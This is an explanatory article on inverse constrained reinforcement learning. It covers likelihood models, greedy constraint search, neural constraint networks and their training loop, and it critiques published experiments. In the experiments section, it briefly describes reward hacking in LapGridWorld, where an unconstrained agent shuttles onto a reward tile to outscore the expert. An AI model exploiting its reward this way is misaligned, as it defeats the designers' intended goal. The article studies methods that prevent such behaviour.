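# Inverse constrained reinforcement learning with neural constraint functions

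## The problem: inferring what an expert avoids

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a branch of machine learning that uses recordings of an expert to infer which situations and actions the expert avoids. The learner is given the reward, a numerical score that represents the expert's goal. It has to infer the constraint, which is the set of things the expert will not do even when they would raise the score. Some researchers call this task inverse constraint learning.

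Many constraints of this kind are unwritten. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of the gap a driver keeps to the car ahead when merging onto a highway. The gap can be smaller in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but it must be larger when the weather is bad, the cars are fast and the road is nearly empty. This is hard to write as a formula, but recordings of good drivers contain a lot of information about it.

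*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2021) illustrates the idea with a cartoon of two bridges. An agent earns more reward the faster it reaches its goal, and the lower bridge is the faster route. In the real world a lion sits on that bridge, but the simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge and is eaten when deployed. The expert takes the upper bridge. An observer who knows the reward can see that the expert gave some of it up, and can conclude from this that something is wrong with the lower bridge, though not what. If the expert had only avoided an area that no sensible route crosses, the observer would have learned almost nothing about that area, because avoiding it gives up no reward.

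### Rewards, costs and budgets

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training of a program to collect reward, usually describes its tasks as Markov decision processes. A state $s$ is the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. An action $a$ is what the agent does there, and a transition probability $p(s'|s,a)$ gives the chance that the next state is $s'$. The reward function $r(s,a)$ attaches a number to each state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy for $T$ steps produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T)$, whose discounted reward is

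$$r(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward at step ten is multiplied by about 0.35.

A constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds two ingredients. One is a cost $c(s,a)$ for each state and action. The other is a budget $\alpha \ge 0$, the largest expected total cost a policy may incur. The task is then

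$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \alpha .$$

The expectation in the second half lets good trajectories offset a bad one. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, illustrate this with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". If a policy produces three equally likely runs that use 1, 2 and 6 units, the average is 3, so the policy satisfies the rule as a soft constraint, which must hold on average over trajectories. It fails the rule as a hard constraint, which no trajectory may violate, because one run uses 6 units.

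Hard constraints fit into the same formula with a budget of zero. If costs are never negative, their average is zero only when every cost is zero, so the policy can never take an action that has a positive cost in the current state. To put the energy rule in this form, we have to include the energy used so far in the state and give a cost of 1 to any action that pushes that total past 3.

Whether a hard constraint is appropriate depends on how predictable the environment is. Gaurav and colleagues note that when actions have random outcomes, a policy can rarely eliminate the chance of a violation, so a hard constraint is too strict. Anwar and colleagues consider only hard constraints, arguing that safety rules and physical limits are often hard. Most early work also considered only hard constraints.

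### The inverse problem, and why the reward is given

Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning searches for a policy given a reward and a cost. ICRL is instead given a set of demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, the decision process with its reward but without its cost, and a budget. It searches for a cost function under which the best policy would generate the trajectories in $\mathcal{D}$. With hard constraints, the unknown is a set $C$ of forbidden state-action pairs. With soft constraints, scaling the cost and a positive budget by the same factor leaves the constraint unchanged, so Gaurav and colleagues fix the budget in advance and learn only the cost.

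Inverse reinforcement learning, which is older and better known than ICRL, uses the same demonstrations but treats the reward as the unknown. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) explains that inverse reinforcement learning recovers the reward of an unconstrained expert, while ICRL recovers the constraint of an expert whose reward is known. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the reverse of the ICRL problem, in which the constraints are known and the reward is unknown.

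Learning both the reward and the constraint is hard because many pairs of them explain the same behaviour. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest path to a goal earns 10 and passes through a particular state, while the second shortest avoids that state and earns 9. The expert always takes the longer path. The state may be off limits, or entering it may carry a penalty slightly larger than 1 that the written reward leaves out. If there is such a penalty, nothing is forbidden and the expert is maximizing a different reward. The demonstrations are identical under both explanations, so more of them would not help.

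Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem even without constraints. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) note in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes a common response to such ambiguity: adding assumptions until the data determine a single answer. Taking the reward as given is one such assumption. It removes the largest source of ambiguity, but several different constraints can still fit the same demonstrations.

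The argument for assuming a known reward is that the goal is usually easy to write down. Anwar and colleagues observe that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing those other things". The "do this" part tends to be simple, such as reaching the destination quickly, and designers are more likely to forget the prohibitions. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two sources for the reward. It can be generic, such as minimizing time or energy, or it can come from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on demonstrations recorded before the constraint existed. In the second case, the method detects what has changed since those demonstrations.

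Most of the literature takes the reward as given. If that reward omits something the expert cares about, the expert's dislike can be inferred as a prohibition. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) describes this error, in which a search that accepts weak evidence marks a passable tile as forbidden because the experts disliked it. The paper's method takes a mixed set of trajectories from several kinds of expert, such as one that prefers grass and one that prefers rocks, and estimates each kind's reward weights together with the forbidden cells they all share. It still needs a list of the terrain features that could matter and the number of expert types, and the tests used grids no larger than 10 by 10.

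### A probability for every trajectory

Real experts are not perfectly consistent, so a single detour may be a mistake. To weigh the evidence, the learner needs a model of how likely each trajectory is under a given reward and constraint. Nearly all the early ICRL work takes this model from Ziebart and colleagues, who used the principle of maximum entropy to resolve the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. They choose the probability distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy while matching the average features of the demonstrations, because it adds no further preference between trajectories. In that distribution, trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

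The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole paths, while some other models of noisy choice assign them to the actions available at each step. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. A model that splits probability evenly at each junction gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

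Scobee and Sastry added constraints by setting the probability of any disallowed trajectory to zero:

$$p(\tau \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)}\, e^{\beta r(\tau)}\, \mathbb{1}_C(\tau), \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta r(\tau')}\, \mathbb{1}_C(\tau').$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory contains no pair from the forbidden set $C$, and 0 otherwise. The partition function $Z(C)$ adds up the weights of all permitted trajectories so that the probabilities sum to one. The parameter $\beta$ sets how close to optimal the expert is, from random behavior at $\beta = 0$ toward optimal behavior as $\beta$ grows.

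For $N$ independent demonstrations the likelihood is the product of these probabilities:

$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta r(\tau_i)}\, \mathbb{1}_C(\tau_i).$$

Because the reward is known, the terms $e^{\beta r(\tau_i)}$ are fixed, and $C$ can change the likelihood in only two ways. If $C$ rules out any demonstration, the likelihood is zero. Otherwise $C$ affects only $Z(C)$, and a smaller $Z(C)$ means a higher likelihood. The constraint that maximizes the likelihood therefore removes as much probability as possible from trajectories the expert could have taken, without ruling out any that the expert did take.

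In the two-bridge example, suppose the lower bridge earns a reward of 2, the upper bridge 1, and a long walk around the water −2, with $\beta = 1$. With nothing forbidden, the model gives the lower bridge a probability of 0.72, the upper bridge 0.27 and the walk 0.01. One demonstration on the upper bridge would be unremarkable, but ten out of ten would have a likelihood of about two in a million. Forbidding the lower bridge raises the probability of the upper one to 0.95 and the likelihood of all ten demonstrations to 0.62. Forbidding the walk instead barely changes the upper bridge's probability, which stays at about 0.27. The expert never took the lower bridge or the walk, but only the absence of the lower bridge is surprising if nothing is forbidden.

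### The greedy search for forbidden pairs

Maximizing this likelihood without any restriction is useless because the optimum forbids everything the expert was not seen doing. This happens because adding a prohibition that the demonstrations don't violate either shrinks $Z(C)$ or leaves it unchanged. Penalizing large sets would discourage this, but the number of possible sets is enormous. A 9-by-9 grid with eight moves per cell has 648 state-action pairs, and so $2^{648}$ candidate sets, or about $10^{195}$.

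Scobee and Sastry avoid both problems by adding one small prohibition at a time. Each prohibition, which they call a minimal constraint, rules out one state with all its actions, one action in all states, or one feature of the environment, such as a type of terrain. (Later papers, including one by Anwar and colleagues, describe the search more simply as adding state-action pairs.) The algorithm starts with an empty set of constraints and repeats these steps.

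1. Compute the maximum-entropy policy for the known reward under the current prohibitions.
2. For each candidate, compute the share of that policy's trajectories that would run into it at least once.
3. Leave out every candidate that conflicts with a demonstration, and pick the one with the largest share among the rest.
4. Check how much closer the predicted trajectories have moved to the demonstrated ones. If the improvement is at or below a threshold, stop. Otherwise keep the new prohibition and go back to the start.

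The Ziebart algorithm counts the total number of visits to a state, so the second step needs a modified version. A trajectory that crosses the same cell five times should count once, because forbidding the cell removes that trajectory only once. If the prohibitions leave a state with no permitted action, any action certain to lead there becomes forbidden too, and the algorithm works backwards until nothing changes.

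Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The raw likelihood would be a poor choice because it falls with every additional demonstration, even when each one is equally probable. In the bridge example, where every demonstration uses the upper bridge, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that bridge's predicted probability. Forbidding the lower bridge reduces the divergence from 1.33 to 0.05, and forbidding the walk as well would reduce it to zero. At a threshold of 0.1, the value Scobee and Sastry settled on, the search keeps the first prohibition and rejects the second. If the walk really is forbidden, the method misses that constraint because the demonstrations contain almost no evidence of it.

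Picking sets that cover as much probability as possible is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, which is hard to solve exactly. A greedy search can commit too early to a poor choice, but after $i$ steps its chosen prohibitions still remove at least $1 - ((i-1)/i)^i$ of the probability that the best possible choice of $i$ prohibitions would remove. This fraction is 75% after two steps and never falls below about 63%. The bound applies to how well the prohibitions fit the demonstrations and does not limit how many of them are false.

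On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the search recovered a feature constraint, an action constraint and several state constraints, all of them real. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom-right corner, so hardly any trajectory would have used that move even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the search overfitted, and the predicted behaviour matched the data closely even though many of the inferred constraints were wrong.

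Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around a central obstacle. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and first learned a reward from people crossing the empty room. The search then detected the obstacle, but marked only some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three elsewhere. The marked squares made the obstacle's other squares unlikely destinations, so the predicted walks avoided the whole obstacle. A method can therefore predict behavior well without inferring the constraint correctly.

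Shah and colleagues still use the greedy search in their 2026 method, with a similar threshold, and call tuning that threshold arguably the most critical step. Their maps show the same weakness. The search found the impassable water tiles, but it also marked several dry tiles that no expert had visited.

### Why a list of pairs is not enough

The search has to examine candidates one by one, and it requires the transition probabilities to compute what share of trajectories each candidate would block. A large state space does not by itself make the computation impractical. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to taxi routes on the Pittsburgh road network, with over 300,000 road segments as states. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, but a recursion over states avoids enumerating them. They also sped up the computation by considering only reasonably good paths. Shah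 and colleagues report that the computation their own method requires scales with the number of states times the number of actions times the length of a trajectory. Their runs with direct paths took about 0.3 seconds on a 5-by-5 grid and just under 1.6 seconds on a 10-by-10 one.

Continuous spaces have no finite list to go through, but they can be divided into cells. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) does this for a continuous system and runs the greedy search on the resulting table. In a test on a two-dimensional pendulum, the inferred constraints carried over well to the original system. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that Anwar and colleagues use as a test, has 18 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions. Dividing each into ten intervals would give $10^{24}$ cells,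 and demonstrations would visit almost none of them.

The other obstacle is that the learner needs a model of the dynamics. A road map shows exactly where each turn leads, but few robots have a comparable model. Random outcomes are a further difficulty because the trajectory formula is exact only when each action has one possible result. Ziebart and colleagues assume that the randomness has little effect on behaviour, and Scobee and Sastry use the same approximation.

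Inverse optimal control, a neighbouring field, avoids the table by using the equations of motion to derive conditions that any optimal trajectory must satisfy, then solving for a constraint that makes the demonstrations satisfy them. According to *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), this approach needs little data but typically requires known, smooth dynamics and a constraint whose general shape the designers can specify in advance. ICRL can work without either, but it requires extensive trial and error, usually in a simulator, during which the learner may break the constraint it is trying to find.

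Anwar and colleagues made the step from lists to networks in 2021. They kept the likelihood of Scobee and Sastry and replaced the indicator with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose adjustable weights are $\theta$ and whose output lies between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbb{1}_C(\tau) \;\approx\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \zeta_\theta(s_t, a_t).$$

An output near 1 marks the pair as allowed, so $\zeta_\theta$ measures feasibility, and the constraint function is $c(s,a) = 1 - \zeta_\theta(s,a)$. A network can extrapolate from similar states to one that no demonstration visited, although its output there may be wrong. Using a network also removes the need for transition probabilities, because its training gradient can be estimated from sampled trajectories instead of a complete sum over $Z(C)$.

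The network method isn't necessarily better for small problems. On a 5-by-5 grid, Shah and colleagues found that it took about thirty times as long as a maximum-likelihood search with a known reward. Most of the extra work comes from sampling, since each change to the network changes which trajectories a constrained policy would produce.

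## Training the constraint network by maximum likelihood

Anwar and colleagues alternate between training a policy and training the constraint network. In the forward step, they train the policy on the known reward under the current constraint function. In the backward step, they update the network's weights to make the demonstrations more probable. Later papers call the method MECL, short for maximum entropy constraint learning, and often use it as a baseline.

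### The likelihood and its gradient

The network takes a state and an action and computes a single number $u$. A sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, turns $u$ into a feasibility between 0 and 1. The networks are small for deep learning. The one for the HalfCheetah robot has one hidden layer of 20 units, and the one for Ant, a four-legged robot with 113 state dimensions, has two hidden layers of 40 units each.

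Replacing the allowed-or-forbidden indicator with the product of the step feasibilities, $\zeta_\theta(\tau) = \prod_t \zeta_\theta(s_t,a_t)$, gives the log-likelihood per demonstration:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\beta r(\tau_i) + \log \zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\Big] - \log Z_\theta, \qquad Z_\theta = \int e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\zeta_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

Training needs the gradient of this expression, which is the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$. The reward terms $\beta r(\tau_i)$ do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out. The difficult term is $\log Z_\theta$, because it involves every possible trajectory. Its gradient is

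$$\nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta = \frac{1}{Z_\theta}\int e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\nabla_\theta \zeta_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau = \int \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\zeta_\theta(\tau)}{Z_\theta}\,\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The second equality uses the identity $\nabla \zeta = \zeta\, \nabla \log \zeta$. The fraction in the last integral is the probability that the maximum-entropy model assigns to $\tau$ under the current constraint. The integral is therefore an average over the trajectories of a learner $\pi_\theta$ that follows this model. With $g_\theta(\tau)$ as shorthand for $\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)$, the whole gradient becomes

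$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[g_\theta(\tau)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[g_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The first term is the average over the expert's demonstrations. The second is the average over the learner's trajectories, and a batch of sampled trajectories is enough to estimate it.

Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, each step contributes separately. The expert term raises the feasibility of a state-action pair in proportion to how often the pair appears in the demonstrations, and the learner term lowers it in proportion to how often the pair appears in the learner's trajectories. On a conference poster, Anwar and colleagues loosely describe the objective as matching the average soft cost of the expert and the agent.

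The reward now affects the gradient only through the learner's behavior. Like the greedy search, this training provides no direct evidence about regions the learner has no reason to enter.

### Two routes and one region

Suppose there are only two routes. Route A earns 2 and crosses a region X. Route B earns 1 and avoids X, and the expert always takes B. Let $z$ be the feasibility of X, let every other step have a feasibility of 1, and set $\beta = 1$. The model's probability for B is then

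$$p(B) = \frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + z\,e^{2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e z}.$$

The demonstrations never touch X, so the expert's average contributes nothing to the gradient for X. The learner's average contributes its probability of taking A. Measured with respect to $\log z$, the gradient is therefore $-p(A)$:

| Feasibility $z$ of region X | Probability of B | Log-likelihood per demonstration | Gradient with respect to $\log z$ |
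|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | −1.31 | −0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The gradient is always negative, so training keeps lowering $z$. Its magnitude shrinks as the model's predictions approach the expert's behavior, but never reaches zero. The sigmoid multiplies the gradient with respect to $u$ by a further factor of $1-z$, so the network also learns slowly in regions it already classifies as allowed, with $z$ close to 1.

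The network can tolerate an occasional mistake by the expert. Suppose the expert takes A once in ten runs. The gradient becomes $0.1 - p(A)$, which is zero when $z$ is about 0.04, so X ends up nearly forbidden. In Scobee and Sastry's search, a single demonstration through X would have removed X from the candidate constraints.

A feasibility $z$ between 0 and 1 acts as a penalty, because multiplying a trajectory's weight by $z$ has the same effect as subtracting $-\log z$ from its reward. At $z = 0.5$ the penalty is 0.69, which is less than A's extra reward of 1, so A still has a probability of 0.58 under the model. The two routes become equally likely only when $z$ falls to 0.37.

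*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) criticizes the trajectory likelihood partly on these grounds. A trajectory with very high reward can look promising even though the network scores some of its steps at about 0.5, and this may lead the agent into unsafe behavior.

Their other objection is that the product is too strict. A single step outside the demonstrated distribution can bring the feasibility of the whole trajectory close to zero, which may make the agent very conservative. Ratings slightly below 1 also compound over long trajectories. If the network rates every step at 0.99, a run of 1,000 steps, the length of the HalfCheetah demonstrations, has a feasibility of only about 0.00004. Which of the two errors dominates depends on how much reward is at stake and how long the trajectories are. Papadopoulos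 and Vouros instead score individual steps with values that combine reward and safety, without trying to recover the constraint itself.

### The penalty on forbidding too much

A flexible network can memorize the demonstrated pairs and approach a useless optimum in which everything undemonstrated is forbidden. The learner would then have to copy the expert's exact path, and would have no permitted move from a starting point the expert never used. Scobee and Sastry avoided this optimum by adding one prohibition at a time.

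Training can also fail at places that every route passes through. Suppose A and B both first pass through the same gate. The gate's feasibility multiplies the weights of A and B equally, so it cancels out of their probabilities. The likelihood is therefore the same whether the network rates the gate at 1 or at 0.01, and random variation in training could move the rating to either value. At 0.01, the next policy would have to treat the gate as forbidden, even though every demonstration passes through it.

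Anwar and colleagues add a penalty to the objective to counter this tendency:

$$R(\theta) = -\delta \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}\,\cup\,\mathcal{S}} \big|\,1 - \zeta_\theta(\tau)\,\big| .$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of trajectories sampled from the learner, and $\delta$ is a constant in $[0, 1)$, set to 0.5 for the grid world and HalfCheetah and 0.6 for Ant. The penalty is smallest when every feasibility is near 1, so with nothing opposing it, the gate moves back toward 1. This is meant to make the network learn the fewest prohibitions that explain the data.

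How well it does so depends on who visits a region. The formula contains a sum, but averaging the penalty separately over the demonstrations and the learner's samples puts it on the same scale as the likelihood. Suppose a share $q$ of the demonstrations and a share $p$ of the learner's trajectories cross a region with feasibility $z$, and all their other steps are fully feasible. The combined gradient with respect to $\log z$ is then

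$$q - p + \delta z\,(p+q).$$

With $\delta = 0.5$ and $z$ close to 1, this is negative only if the learner crosses the region more than three times as often as the expert. With $\delta = 0.6$, the threshold rises to four times. The penalty therefore makes the network insensitive to moderate differences in how often the two visit a region, which is sensible when there are few demonstrations.

The penalty protects a region much less if the expert never enters it. With $q = 0$, the gradient is $-p(1-\delta z)$, which is negative for every permitted $\delta$, so the penalty slows the prohibition but cannot prevent it. This is fine in the two-route example, since X should be forbidden. But the same gradient also pushes the network to forbid a harmless region that the learner sometimes enters and the expert happened not to visit.

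The penalty can also have almost no effect on the weights when trajectories are long, because its gradient on a trajectory is proportional to the trajectory's feasibility, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$. A new network that rates each step at about 0.5 gives a 1,000-step trajectory a feasibility of practically zero. Applying the penalty to each step separately would avoid this.

### Reusing old trajectories

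The learner's average in the gradient must come from a policy that follows the current constraint function, so the exact method would have to train a new policy and sample from it after every change to the network. Because policy training takes most of the time, Anwar and colleagues update the network several times for each policy and reweight the trajectories to correct for how the network has changed since that policy was trained.

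Let $\bar\theta$ be the network weights at the time the policy was trained. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another by giving more weight to samples that the first distribution makes more likely. The reward of a trajectory is the same under both networks, so it cancels, and the weight of a trajectory depends only on feasibilities:

$$\omega(\tau) = \frac{\zeta_\theta(\tau)}{\zeta_{\bar\theta}(\tau)}, \qquad \nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\bar\theta}}\big[\omega(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\bar\theta}}\big[\omega(\tau)\big]} .$$

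This formula is exact for maximum-entropy policies, but the algorithm uses a simpler one. Anwar and colleagues drop the denominator, which equals $Z_\theta/Z_{\bar\theta}$, assuming that the two partition functions are nearly equal. They also replace the weight of the whole trajectory with a weight for each step, equal to the step's new feasibility divided by its old feasibility.

The per-step weights are much more stable. If the network's output rises by 1% at every step of a 1,000-step run, the trajectory's weight is about 21,000, while each step's weight is 1.01. However, the derivation treats the weight at each step as unrelated to the weights at other steps, which is often false. Suppose a route crosses two regions, with one step in each, and the network halves the feasibility of both. The whole route should then have a weight of a quarter, but each step gets a weight of a half.

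The two-route example shows how large the error from dropping the denominator can be. Suppose the policy was trained at $z = 0.5$, so that it takes A with probability 0.58. If $z$ falls to 0.45, the correct probability is 0.55 and the weighted old samples give 0.52. If $z$ falls to 0.1, the correct probability is 0.21, but the weighted samples give 0.12. Without weights, the estimate would stay at 0.58 and the network would keep lowering $z$. The weights move the estimate in the right direction but too far, and the approximation is acceptable only while the network stays close to its old version.

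For this reason the algorithm stops updating the network when the old and new policies differ too much. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in both directions. Anwar and colleagues do not compute the divergences directly, because they have no samples from the new policy. They use two bounds based on the trajectory weights. In these bounds, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}$ is an average over the old policy's trajectories, and $\bar\omega$ is the average weight:

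$$D_{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new}) \le 2\log\bar\omega, \qquad D_{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\omega\log\omega]}{\bar\omega} - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\log\omega].$$

The second bound is correct for maximum-entropy policies, but the first is wrong because its derivation inverts the weight partway through. When $z$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the average weight is 0.54 and the first formula gives −1.24. A KL divergence can't be negative, and the true value is 0.31. The experiments used a limit of 10 for the first formula and 2.5 for the second. The first can reach 10 only if the average weight rises above 148, so it never stops an update that mostly lowers feasibilities. Only the second check can stop those updates. In the example above, it gives 0.58 when the true divergence is 0.27, so it would tend to stop early.

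### The complete loop

The algorithm takes as input the demonstrations, a simulator with the known reward, and the two KL limits. It then runs as follows.

1. Set the weights of the constraint network and the policy at random.
2. Train the policy to earn reward while keeping its expected cost under the current constraint function within the budget.
3. Sample a set of trajectories from that policy.
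4. For every step in those trajectories, divide the network's current feasibility by its feasibility when step 2 took place.
5. Change the network's weights along the gradient, using the demonstrations, the weighted samples and the penalty.
6. Estimate both KL divergences. If either has reached its limit, go back to step 2.
7. Otherwise repeat steps 3 to 6, up to ten times in the published experiments, and then go back to step 2.

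The process ends after a fixed number of passes through step 2. On their conference slides, Anwar and colleagues list the penalty, the weights and the KL stop as "training tricks", separate from the objective.

Step 2 uses a constrained policy-gradient method. In theory, the constraint is hard, so the budget should be zero. But a sigmoid never outputs exactly 1, so every action has some cost, and no policy could meet a budget of zero. Anwar and colleagues say they therefore set the budget to a very small value, although their table of settings lists it as 0.0.

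The derivation also requires the policy to maximize its entropy along with its reward, because otherwise its trajectories do not follow the maximum-entropy distribution. The table lists the entropy weight as 0.0 in every experiment. A policy trained that way is still somewhat random, but it comes closer to always choosing the best route it has found. In the two-route example, it would take A nearly every time until the cost of X outweighed the extra reward, and then almost never. The gradient would stay large until that switch and then nearly disappear, rather than fading gradually from 0.73 to 0.03, so $z$ would stay roughly where it was at the switch. The network's output is therefore better read as a learned score than as a calibrated probability that an action is allowed.

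### Conflicting updates and forgotten constraints

As the learner improves, it visits the same states as the expert, so the two halves of the gradient push the network's outputs for those states in opposite directions. They would cancel with unlimited samples, but with a limited number the network receives small random changes in both directions. Peng and Billard (2024) argue in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* that these conflicts slow training and tend to make the network classify safe, demonstrated states as forbidden. This happens because the learner term pushes the network to classify everything the learner visits as forbidden, although most steps of a trajectory that breaks a rule are harmless.

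Each round of training uses samples only from the latest policy, so the network can lose old prohibitions while learning new ones. The greedy search avoided this because it kept every prohibition it added, whereas a network stores all its prohibitions in the same weights. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, call this loss "constraint forgetting" and illustrate it with a rectangular obstacle. In the first round, the learner cuts through the left side, and the network marks that side as forbidden. The learner then moves elsewhere, so no new samples come from the left side, and noise in later updates can make the network mark it as allowed again. To prevent this, they save the states with the lowest feasibility from each round and reuse them in later rounds.

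Both problems come from estimating the gradient with small batches from a changing policy, not from the likelihood objective itself. With exact averages, overlapping visits would cancel, and a forgotten prohibition would reduce the likelihood as soon as the model began predicting route A again. The learner may eventually return to a reopened region, and the network can then relearn the prohibition, but a run that stops before then will return a constraint that still permits the region.

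### The first experiments

Anwar and colleagues first tested the method on reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through behavior that its designers did not intend. In LapGridWorld, an 11-by-11 grid with a rectangular track, the agent can move clockwise or anticlockwise and earns a reward of 3 each time it moves onto a tile with a dollar sign. The designers want it to drive clockwise around the track. If an agent only maximizes reward, it moves back and forth onto one dollar tile and earns more than the expert, which drives full laps. The learner received one demonstration of 200 steps. To prevent this behavior, the network only has to assign low feasibility to anticlockwise moves.

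The other two tests used simulated robots. HalfCheetah earned reward for the distance it covered in each step, in either direction, and its learner received ten demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. Ant earned reward for moving away from its starting point, and its learner received 45 demonstrations of 500 steps each. Both robots move backwards more easily than forwards, so the designers forbade every state with a position below $x = -3$. An unconstrained robot runs backwards into the forbidden region, while the expert runs forwards. The network received the robot's whole state and action and had to learn that only one coordinate mattered.

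The comparison included two other ways to train the network. One trained it as a binary classifier to tell the expert's trajectories from the learner's. The other adapted GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, to use the known reward. Anwar and colleagues measured the average number of constraint violations per step, and the reward earned in a version of each environment that ends the episode at the first violation. They ran LapGridWorld with five random seeds and the robot environments with ten.

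The maximum likelihood method and the GAIL variant both matched the expert's performance, while the binary classifier did much worse. The first two differed only when the constraints learned on Ant were applied to two other robots, where both baselines forbade too much.

These results show that the learner obeyed the rule, but they are weak evidence of how accurately the network located the wall. If the network also forbade the strip between the starting point and $x = -3$, a robot that runs forward from the start would still earn full reward with no violations, even though the boundary was in the wrong place. The rule was also very simple, with one threshold on one coordinate and a reward that sends the unconstrained robot straight through it. Peng and Billard point out that the maximum-entropy methods had been applied in practice only to flat boundaries of this kind, and found that the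 methods did relatively poorly on more nonlinear constraints.

Anwar and colleagues also ran an ablation on HalfCheetah, switching off the importance weights, the KL stop, or both to see whether they mattered. They varied the number of network updates per policy and ran each version with five seeds. They concluded that both parts were important to the method's success. This fits the math, since without the weights the network keeps responding to behavior that a new policy would no longer show. But the ablation covered only one robot and one constraint, and it did not test the penalty.

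### Random outcomes, tolerated violations and simulators

Anwar and colleagues list three limits of their method. The first is that the trajectory formula holds only in deterministic environments. When outcomes are random, the method can infer a constraint that doesn't exist. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 1, or a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so a sensible expert declines it. The formula treats each outcome as a separate trajectory that the agent could have chosen and gives the winning one a weight of $e^5$, so it predicts that the expert will take the certain reward only 2% of the time. If the expert takes it every time, the best explanation under the formula is that gambling is forbidden.

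Sampling from a simulator reduces this error because the learner then wins the gamble at its true rate, but the samples no longer come from the distribution used to derive the gradient. Liu and colleagues describe how later methods replaced the formula with one based on causal entropy, in which the probability of each action depends only on the information the agent has when it chooses. In the example, this model gives a probability of 0.62 to choosing the certain reward, so an expert who always takes it is much less surprising.

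The method also covers only hard constraints. Under a soft constraint, the demonstrations can contain states that the network is supposed to forbid, and the expert term will raise the feasibility of those states. A soft constraint is a rule about averages, and no setting of the network can represent such a rule as a set of forbidden state-action pairs. Gaurav and colleagues developed their method for soft constraints.

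The third limit is that training requires a simulator, which is difficult to build for some systems, such as industrial plants. Anwar and colleagues suggested learning from recorded data alone as a future extension. Such methods now exist, but Zhang and colleagues note that the main earlier one needs a second set of recordings from policies that may have broken the constraint, and collecting these can be unsafe. They also note that ICRL methods in general have few theoretical guarantees about how accurately they recover the constraint.

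## Optimizing a policy under a constraint that keeps changing

Each round of the loop starts by using reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a policy that maximizes the known reward under the current constraint function and budget. This step returns the policy and a new batch of trajectories, which the constraint update compares with the demonstrations.

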